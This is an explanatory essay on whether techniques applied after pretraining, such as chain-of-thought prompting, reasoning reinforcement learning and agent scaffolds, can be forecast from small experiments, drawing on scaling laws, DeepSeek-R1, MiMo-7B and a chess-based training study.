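# Can techniques that need a large pretrained model be studied and forecast with small runs?

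## What these techniques are and what counts as a small run

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, has historically taken most of the money, and the resulting model is called the base model. Developers then apply further techniques to the base model, such as prompting it to write out its reasoning, training it with rewards for correct answers, or adding software that lets it use tools.

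Researchers can forecast the results of pretraining by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their results and extending it to estimate how well a model trained with far more compute will predict text. It is much less clear whether techniques applied after pretraining can be forecast this way, because several of them seem to do little until the base model is already strong. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that multiple accounts say reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, and takes this as a sign that models needed a certain level of ability first. A technique is base-dependent when its benefit is small, absent or negative unless the base model is already strong. A researcher who tries such a technique on a small model may see no effect, and then has no trend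 to extrapolate.

### Why small runs can forecast pretraining

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. For pretraining, a simple product comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens the network processes in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token. There are about two on the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, and about four on the backward pass, when the training software calculates how to adjust every parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²),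 or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chinchilla came out of the work that gave the field its best-known forecasting formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed that the loss of a finished model depends on its parameters and tokens as follows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, the average error of next-token prediction on text outside the training data; lower is better. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no predictor can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling N cuts the first term by about a fifth.

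A formula like this, fitted to data and used to extrapolate, is called a scaling law. To fit one, researchers train a ladder of models, varying N and D, and record the final loss of each. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. An optimisation program then searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. To forecast a larger model's loss, researchers put its N and D into the fitted formula.

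*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to data reconstructed from the original plots and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 2.81 for a model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. For Chinchilla's parameter and token counts, it gives about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the irreducible loss E. The Chinchilla run takes about 30,000 times as much compute as the smaller one.

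The forecasts have held up in tests. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, would perform better if trained with the same compute on four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Delphi, a 2026 suite of open models, provides a more direct test. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the Marin team registered a forecast in advance for the suite's largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

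Reaching this accuracy takes care. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimiser in the original Chinchilla fit had stopped too early. The published constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are highly sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so the scaling law emerges only after a far more extensive search for good settings than most researchers run. In the tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted less accurately the further the target run was beyond the runs used to fit it.

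Better text prediction also does not always translate into better problem solving. According to Marin, below roughly 10²¹ FLOP its models score near chance on benchmarks even while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. Forecasting benchmark scores therefore requires a second fitted curve that relates those probabilities to scores. The techniques that follow are all meant to improve problem solving, so a forecast of loss alone cannot show how much they will help.

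### Three techniques that build on a base model

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest of the three because it changes only the text that goes into the model. The user asks for the steps of a solution before the answer, or puts a few worked solutions into the prompt for the model to imitate. Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20. A model that answers immediately must produce 77 without writing any intermediate steps. With a chain of thought, it first lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, then adds them one at a time, and each partial sum becomes part of the input for the next step. The method can only help if the individual steps are mostly right, because an early mistake also becomes input for later steps.

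Reinforcement learning for reasoning, or reasoning RL, does change the model's parameters. It needs problems with answers that a program can check: a number to compare, or a piece of code to run against tests. Much of the published work uses a procedure from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of separate answers to the same question. Random sampling makes the answers differ.
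2. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Then the next round begins with new samples.

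Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert describes the update in the fourth step as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. Other terms in the procedure keep each update small and stop the model from drifting far from where it began. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a particular risk for weak models.

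The *DeepSeekMath* experiment sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. The 1-or-0 check became the usual choice later. The seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. That model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked examples. Other developers start closer to the raw base model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a reinforcement-learning run that began with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. Any comparison of how much RL adds has to account for this difference in earlier training.

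An agent scaffold, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, is ordinary software that runs a model in a loop without changing its parameters. If the task is to repair a bug, the scaffold assembles a prompt with the bug report, a list of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. The loop continues, possibly for hundreds of steps, until the model issues a command to finish or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A base model that cannot write a valid command, or cannot understand an error message, gains little from the loop, however well the scaffold is designed.

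### Measuring success over several attempts

Models sample their answers at random, so the same model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts.

Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. They draw a larger number of samples n for each problem, count the number c that are correct, and compute

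pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible k-sized draws that contain no correct answer. Averaging over problems gives the score for the benchmark.

The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. If 2 of 200 samples for a problem are correct, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 75%. An experimenter who looks only at pass@1 might well conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

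### What can be small about a small run

A small run is an experiment far cheaper than a frontier one, and there is more than one way to make it cheap.

The first is to use a small base model. Microsoft AI does this with a ladder for pretraining decisions, which has eight model sizes from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (the part of the network that each token passes through). The company runs most of its architecture experiments in a range that starts at 100 tokens per parameter, and training the smallest model at that ratio takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The main pretraining phase of the final model, on 30 trillion tokens, took nearly 80,000 times as much compute. Someone could apply reasoning RL or a scaffold to each model on such a ladder and measure how the benefit changes with size.

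A small run can also use a strong base model and apply only a little of the technique, such as a few hundred steps of RL instead of many thousands, or a scaffold with a tight limit on steps. This can save a lot of compute. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe quotes an estimate that the RL behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% of the compute of its pretraining. A short trial would use a fraction of that. But the experiment takes little compute only for someone who already has the strong base model, and it doesn't directly show how well the technique would work on a base model that nobody has trained yet.

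A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Most models' names include the parameter count, but this is only one factor in the compute formula. Developers often train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run afterwards.

| Base model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Figures from |
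|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one of the smaller runs | 6.7 billion | 7 billion | 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | Marin |
| Delphi, largest run | 25 billion | 600 billion | 24 | 9.0 × 10²² | Marin |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | van Duijn and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | van Duijn and colleagues |
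| MAI-Base-1, main phase | 35 billion active | 30 trillion | 857 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Microsoft AI |

Meta's Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters but took more compute to pretrain. It also took about eight times as much compute as the largest Delphi model, which has three times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. Held applied reasoning RL to that Delphi model in *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* and still called it a weak base. After training, it reliably solved problems that need one operation or one known formula, but scored about 29% on the harder levels of MATH. So we may learn little about base models pretrained with little compute from a successful RL experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model, or about strong base models from a poor result at 25 billion.

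Distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the accounting further. Much of the distilled model's skill can come from the compute used to train its teacher, but its own 6ND leaves that compute out.

### Four answers to the question

Can researchers study techniques that need a large pretrained model with small runs and extrapolate the results, as they do for pretraining, or must they start with models near the frontier to make a forecast? Much of the disagreement is about the threshold, the level of base-model ability below which a technique gives no measurable gain.

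One answer is that forecasts must start near the frontier, because models below the threshold give researchers no trend to extend. Another is that small base models can show the effect if researchers choose suitable tasks, training data and measurements. A third is to apply the technique briefly to a strong base model, then fit a curve to that short run to predict a longer one. The fourth is to forecast from many published models by relating each model's measured ability to its gain from the technique.

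## The case that forecasts must start near the frontier

Several experiments since 2022 have each found a technique that helps large models but does nothing for small ones, or makes them worse. A researcher with only the small models would have had good reason to abandon the technique. People who argue that forecasts must start near the frontier take these results as a general warning about small base models.

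### Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022

The best-known early case is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google. They wrote step-by-step solutions to eight word problems and placed them in the prompt before each test question. For comparison, they also gave the models example problems with only the final answers. The models included four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's PaLM, from 8 billion to 540 billion.

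The worked solutions helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, they more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. They lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The small models wrote fluent but illogical solutions, and often gave no answer that the researchers could extract. They failed even at joining the last letters of two names, although the prompt showed every step and they only had to repeat the steps with new names. In control experiments, Wei and colleagues had larger models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or put the reasoning after the answer. The models scored about the same as they did without any reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the steps, which helps explain why the small models failed when their steps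 were illogical.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method's success could not be predicted just by extrapolating from small models. A researcher whose largest model had 8 billion parameters would probably have found that the method hurt performance, and extrapolating from those results would have predicted the same for larger models. But they pointed out that model size often goes together with other factors, such as training compute. Their experiment can't show which of these a model needs for the method to work.

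Chains of thought no longer require 100 billion parameters to be useful, though larger models still score higher. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, tested recent reasoning models on difficult benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 59.4%, against 65.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 59.5%, against 66.9% for the 120-billion-parameter version.

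However, some of the small models' skill comes from larger ones. Lambert writes in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that Alibaba trained its lightweight Qwen3 models by distillation from stronger models. Small models without such training can do worse when they reason. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting lowered average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks by 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 4.3 points for the 7B version. These benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, so part of the loss may come from the type of task.

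### Reinforcement learning on bases of different sizes

The most direct evidence on reasoning RL comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It measured progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check. Over 10,400 training steps, pass@1 on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's chains of thought became much longer.

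According to an appendix, the team first tried two smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters, all active for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, only some active for each token. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves, and their reasoning became no more accurate. The team then moved to base models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw substantial gains. They recommend that researchers who want to test RL from scratch use sufficiently large and expressive models.

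This passage comes close to stating the view directly, and the team behind it had run the small experiments and got the wrong answer from them. But it gives no scores or run lengths for the failed attempts, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly the team tested the small models.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with direct RL for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when fine-tuned, without any RL, on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. A distilled 7B model reached 55.5%, which also beat the 32B model trained with direct RL. Training a much larger model first and distilling from it was therefore the more effective way to make a small model reason. A researcher without the larger model could not have run the distillation experiment and would have seen only the weaker result.

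In the same paper, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of direct RL. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 7.9%, and OpenAI's much more capable general model GPT-4o scored 9.3%. DeepSeek chose this base because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared, so its pretraining data could not have included text from such models. RL can evidently work on a base of this size if the pretraining is suitable.

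Lambert calls the ability that reasoning RL needs in a base model a "capability floor". He points out that the main ideas are older than the models that made them famous, which fits the view that earlier base models were too weak for the technique. But he also attributes its recent success to more stable training methods and to the clear rewards that mathematics and code provide. Some early failures on small models may therefore have come from immature methods.

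### Fine-tuning on 29 examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar split between large and small models with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 reasoning traces, the full chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a set of problems. This was enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in the 32B model, but the 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse.

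One possible explanation is that a larger model has more parameters to adjust. To test this, the researchers trained the 32B model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. They used the smallest correction the method allows, which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full training and far fewer than the 1.5B model has in total. The 32B model still improved substantially. The researchers suggest that the larger model may already have some of the reasoning ability before this training.

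The study's small models became better at predicting held-out text while their reasoning scores stagnated or fell. A researcher forecasting from loss would have been too optimistic about the small models and would have had no indication of how much more the 32B model would gain.

Still, 29 examples is very little training. With 800,000 examples, DeepSeek brought a 1.5B model to 28.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the threshold depends on how much training the model gets. An experiment that combines a small base model with little training is probably the most likely to find no effect.

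### Random changes to a model's weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how easy it is to find an improved version of a model near its pretrained weights. They added random noise to the weights and tested whether the model's score went up. They call the share of random changes that succeed the solution density:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the model's weights, ε is the random noise, s is the score on a task, and m is the required improvement. If δ(0.05) is 0.1, one in ten random changes raises accuracy by at least five percentage points.

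In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density of good solutions near the model's weights rose steadily with size. Good solutions are so rare near a small model's weights that only a directed search such as gradient descent is likely to find them, but they are common enough near a large model's weights for random guessing to work.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generate thousands of random variants of a model, score each on a small set of problems, keep the best 50, and combine their answers to each new question by vote. They tested the method across model sizes on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. It did not improve GPT-2, an old model with 0.1 billion parameters, and helped a model with 0.5 billion only a little. Accuracy rose rapidly once models reached about 1.5 billion parameters. The relative gain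 shrank for larger models because they already did well without the method. A forecaster who measured only models below one billion parameters would have missed the rise. Measuring only the steep part might have led them to expect too much of larger models.

This is weaker evidence about reasoning partly because, as the paper itself notes, a random change counts as a solution if it raises the benchmark score for any reason, including better formatting. Gan and Isola found that for a 3B model on GSM8K, formatting fixes accounted for 19.0% of the test problems and newly solved problems for 12.3%.

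The other concerns the explanation for the gains. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. They added a fixed set of random numbers to the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, and kept the selection and voting steps. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 model-task pairs. For strong models, sampling many answers and taking the most common one gave much of the benefit. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can account for the gains, although they do not rule out useful structure in the weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in larger models.

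The benefit rises with model size whichever explanation is right. But if the method works by finding correct answers that a model already gives some of the time, researchers could look for those answers directly by sampling. The density of successful random changes also varies between tasks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a later search over 72 pairs of models and behaviours. The share of pairs with any successful change ranged from zero to 17%, depending on how far the weights could move before the behaviour was lost. For three behaviours, the search found none in any model. A threshold found on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold on another.

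Gan and Isola also reproduced the effect in a very small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random changes to this network were useless. After pretraining on many types of curve, some of the randomly changed networks fitted a test curve well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted straight lines almost perfectly and had no room to improve. So researchers can study at least some of the mechanism with little compute, even if they can't use the small network to predict the size at which a language model will begin to benefit.

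### From failed small runs to a claim about forecasting

None of these experiments shows by itself that forecasts must start near the frontier. The argument needs several further steps:

1. Some techniques bring no benefit, or do harm, until the base model's ability passes a threshold. Above it, the benefit grows.
2. Results from below the threshold do not show where it lies or how quickly the benefit grows above it.
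3. Base models that are cheap to pretrain fall below the threshold.
4. No other measurement on these cheap models, such as their loss, can stand in for the missing benefit.
5. A forecaster therefore needs results from base models above the threshold. When a technique is new, these are models near the frontier.

A simple model makes the second step clearer. Suppose the benefit g depends on the base model's ability a as follows:

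g(a) = 0 if a < a\*, and g(a) = k × (a − a\*) if a ≥ a\*

The threshold is a\*, and k is the rate at which the benefit grows above it. A researcher tests models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 and finds no benefit in any of them. These results fit a\* = 4 and k = 10, but they fit a\* = 40 and k = 1 equally well. A model with an ability of 10 would have a benefit of 60 under the first pair and none under the second. Testing more models with abilities below 4, or testing the same ones more precisely, would not help the researcher choose between the two pairs.

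Thresholds this sharp would be a strong reason to start forecasts near the frontier, but the experiments show only that researchers measured no benefit in weak models. The true benefit may have been positive but too small to detect, particularly in RL, where a weak model seldom earns a reward. If so, a sensitive enough measurement would reveal a trend.

The claim that no other measurement can stand in for the benefit also goes beyond the evidence. The study with 29 traces shows only that one natural candidate, validation loss, can mislead. The claim that small base models fall below the threshold depends on what makes a base model capable, and a counterexample soon appeared.

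### MiMo-7B and the trouble with counting parameters

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. At the end of April, Xiaomi released MiMo-7B, which has about as many parameters as the dense model on which DeepSeek's RL had failed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, gives a score of 56.4% on AIME 2024 for the version of MiMo-7B that Xiaomi trained by direct RL. This is higher than five of the six results the survey lists for direct RL on Qwen2.5-32B.

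| Base model | Parameters | Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early attempts | 7 billion; 16 billion | Direct RL | No meaningful gain | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | Direct RL | 22.3% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | Direct RL, two projects | 36.7% and 43.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 7 billion | Direct RL | 56.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
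| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Direct RL, six projects | 47.0% to 60.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Direct RL | 77.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | *DeepSeek-R1* |

Results of direct RL on 7-billion-parameter base models have ranged from no meaningful gain to 56.4%, so parameter count is a poor measure of the threshold.

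In *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's team attributes the result largely to pretraining. They report training the base model on about 25 trillion tokens and taking particular care to preserve equations and code when extracting text from web pages. In the second of three stages, they raised the share of mathematics and code to about 70%. In the third, about 10% of the data was synthetic answers to problems in mathematics, code and creative writing. Before any RL, the base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

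RL then added 23.5 points to a model that was already good at these problems. The team argues that RL's success depends on the base model's reasoning potential. They agree with DeepSeek on this, but disagree about whether a base model has to be large to have that potential. Lambert similarly concludes from MiMo that the share of mathematics and code in the pretraining data limits what RL can achieve.

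MiMo-7B's success may owe something to better RL as well as to a better base model, so it isn't a clean test of the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues note that Xiaomi used a modified version of DeepSeek's RL procedure that leaves out questions the model always or never answers correctly. The synthetic pretraining data came from more advanced reasoning models, so some of the base model's skill probably did too.

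### What survives of the view

MiMo-7B also doesn't show that a base model pretrained with little compute is enough. Its pretraining took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²), or 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the 6ND formula. That is more than three times the compute used for GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters, and nearly twelve times that used for the largest Delphi model, the 25-billion-parameter base that Held found to be weak. These comparisons suggest that pretraining compute is a better guide to the threshold than size, although the effect of Xiaomi's data choices shows that data matters too.

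The requirement for a frontier model may also be temporary. MiMo-7B was released only about three months after DeepSeek-R1. Once a technique is known to work, other developers can design smaller base models for it and use the strongest models to generate training data. This does little to help forecasters, because a forecast is most useful before anyone has shown that the technique works.

The strongest part of this view is its warning that a technique's failure on a weak base model is little evidence of how it will perform on a strong one. The same is true at the frontier, where a technique that needs a better base model than any in existence will look useless even to the leading developers. Starting near the frontier therefore does not guarantee a good forecast.

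Researchers who already have a strong base model also don't always need much compute or data to experiment on it. With only 29 examples, the 32B model showed an effect that did not appear in smaller models. Gan and Isola's random search on a 7B model took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

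## The case that small models can be made to show the effect

In most of the failed small runs, researchers used a smaller model but kept the task the same. DeepSeek tried the same contest problems on a 7-billion-parameter model as on a 671-billion-parameter one, and Google's researchers used the same word problems at every model size. To study a technique with little compute, a researcher could also simplify the task until even a tiny network is good enough at it for the technique to work.

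On this view, the threshold depends on both the model and the task. Reasoning RL needs a base model that sometimes gets the answer right, and how much pretraining that takes depends on how hard and varied the problems are. If so, a ladder of tiny models trained on one narrow subject should show the same pattern as a ladder of large general ones, and researchers could fit a curve to it.

### A complete training pipeline for chess

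Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced every stage of training a reasoning model, using chess instead of language. Chess works well for this because a program can check every move, records of human games are plentiful, and 81 distinct tokens are enough to represent them. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it goes to, and a flag for special cases such as check.

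In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess. The team trained ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest budget is about a five-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

SFT then taught the models to reason before they moved. The reasoning consists of possible continuations of the game, without any words. To produce examples, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves for each puzzle and played out several continuations of each, typically about five moves long. A program merged these lines into a tree and wrote it out branch by branch. A verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish picked the best line, which became the answer for the models to imitate.

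The last stage was RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. A model received a reward of 1 if it played every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The team used Group Relative Policy Optimization with eight attempts per puzzle and ran it for 1,000 to 5,000 steps on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They started from several levels of pretraining at each size, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps take about 160 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.

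The SFT stage also produced a small effect that depended on the base model. Shen and colleagues compared training on reasoning traces with training on the correct moves alone. The traces gave a higher pass@16 for the models with 200 and 680 million parameters, especially on hard puzzles, but the team reports no such advantage for the models with 20 and 50 million.

Some of that difference may be due to a fault in the runs. The team had planned to adjust how the network tracks token positions in long sequences, but the adjustment did not take effect. Turning it on improved the results, particularly for the smaller models. A researcher could easily mistake a fault like this for a threshold in model size.

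### A law that joins pretraining to RL

Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty after RL. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, L the pretraining loss and C_RL the compute used for RL. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which the team set at 10²⁰ FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracketed term is zero, so f(L) is the value of R at the reference amount of RL compute.

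The fitted version of this first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

The score rises more and more steeply as the loss falls. The rise has a limit, because pretraining cannot bring the loss below 0.412, the irreducible loss that the team estimated for human games.

The second term gives the effect of more or less RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g(N, T) to the score, and this slope depends on the base model:

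g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

When the team refitted the law, leaving out one model size at a time, b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, while c ranged from 0.004 to 0.014. With b at 0.017, a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains an extra 1.7 percentage points from every tenfold increase in RL compute. Parameters have a weaker effect than tokens. The straight line in log C_RL approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it can't continue indefinitely.

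The team also fitted a curve for the score after SFT but before RL. Together, the two curves give the benefit of RL at different levels of pretraining:

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 |

These are calculations from the fitted curves, and the curve for scores before RL fits the data only moderately well. Still, they show what a technique that depends on the base model looks like when researchers can measure its effect in even the weakest models tested. The gain is small for weak models and grows quickly as they improve, but it doesn't suddenly appear at a particular loss. Part of this smoothness comes from the choice of formula, because an exponential curve has no sharp corner.

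In chess, pretraining loss strongly predicted the score after RL. Shen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two, which has a magnitude of 1 when both put the runs in exactly the same order or exactly the reverse. The magnitude was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss was less closely related to the scores before RL. In the experiment with 29 reasoning traces, by contrast, loss improved in small models while their reasoning scores stagnated. The argument for starting near the frontier depends on loss being uninformative about a technique's benefit, but in chess it was highly informative.

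The 0.99 is based partly on extrapolation. By the team's own compute formula, even a 5,000-step run on the 50-million-parameter model uses at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the smaller models' scores at 10²⁰ FLOP come from extending the fitted line past the end of their runs.

The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84. The relationship weakened on the easiest puzzles because the best models already solved nearly all of them.

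### Predicting runs left out of the fit

Shen and colleagues removed each of the 36 runs in turn, refitted the two terms to the other 35 and predicted the missing one. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they estimated the loss from N and T, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. They also made predictions for two model sizes that they had not used in the fit, 32 and 410 million parameters, and the typical error was 2.3 points with estimated losses.

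In the test most relevant to forecasting, the team left out all the runs at 680 million parameters, the largest size, and predicted them from models with at most 200 million. The error rose to 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they left out any of the smaller sizes. So the law extrapolates, though noticeably less well than it interpolates. The step in model size was also only a little more than threefold, and forecasts of frontier models involve much larger steps.

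The law also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At low budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak base achieves little. The best share for RL rises as the budget grows, from 5% to 32% in the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model. Across model sizes, the fitted law gives a share of about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million one. The upward trend is robust, but the exact percentages mean little because many splits give almost the same score.

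Because of this trend, a forecaster who compared pretraining with RL only at the smallest budget would conclude that RL was a poor use of compute, which would be wrong at a larger budget. In chess, a few more small runs are enough to show the change.

### The same pattern in mathematical text

Shen's team repeated part of the experiment with language. They pretrained a model with the OLMo-2 architecture and about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text, about 70% of it mathematical. They saved 14 versions of the model during pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They then trained each version the same way, with SFT on roughly 860,000 worked solutions followed by up to 3,000 steps of RL on problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection.

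As in chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship tightened as RL compute increased. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

Counting all 1.48 billion parameters, pretraining the final version took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 600 times less than Xiaomi used for MiMo-7B. Versions trained on fewer than about 110 billion tokens took less than 10²¹ FLOP, the level below which Marin's general models score near chance on benchmarks. The comparison is loose because Marin's models did not have this SFT, but it suggests that math-heavy pretraining, followed by SFT on many worked solutions, can make the effect of RL measurable on a base model trained with very little compute by current standards.

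The check is partial because the team varied only the amount of pretraining and used a single model size. It can't show how the slope depends on the number of parameters, or whether a fit to small language models would predict the results of a larger one.

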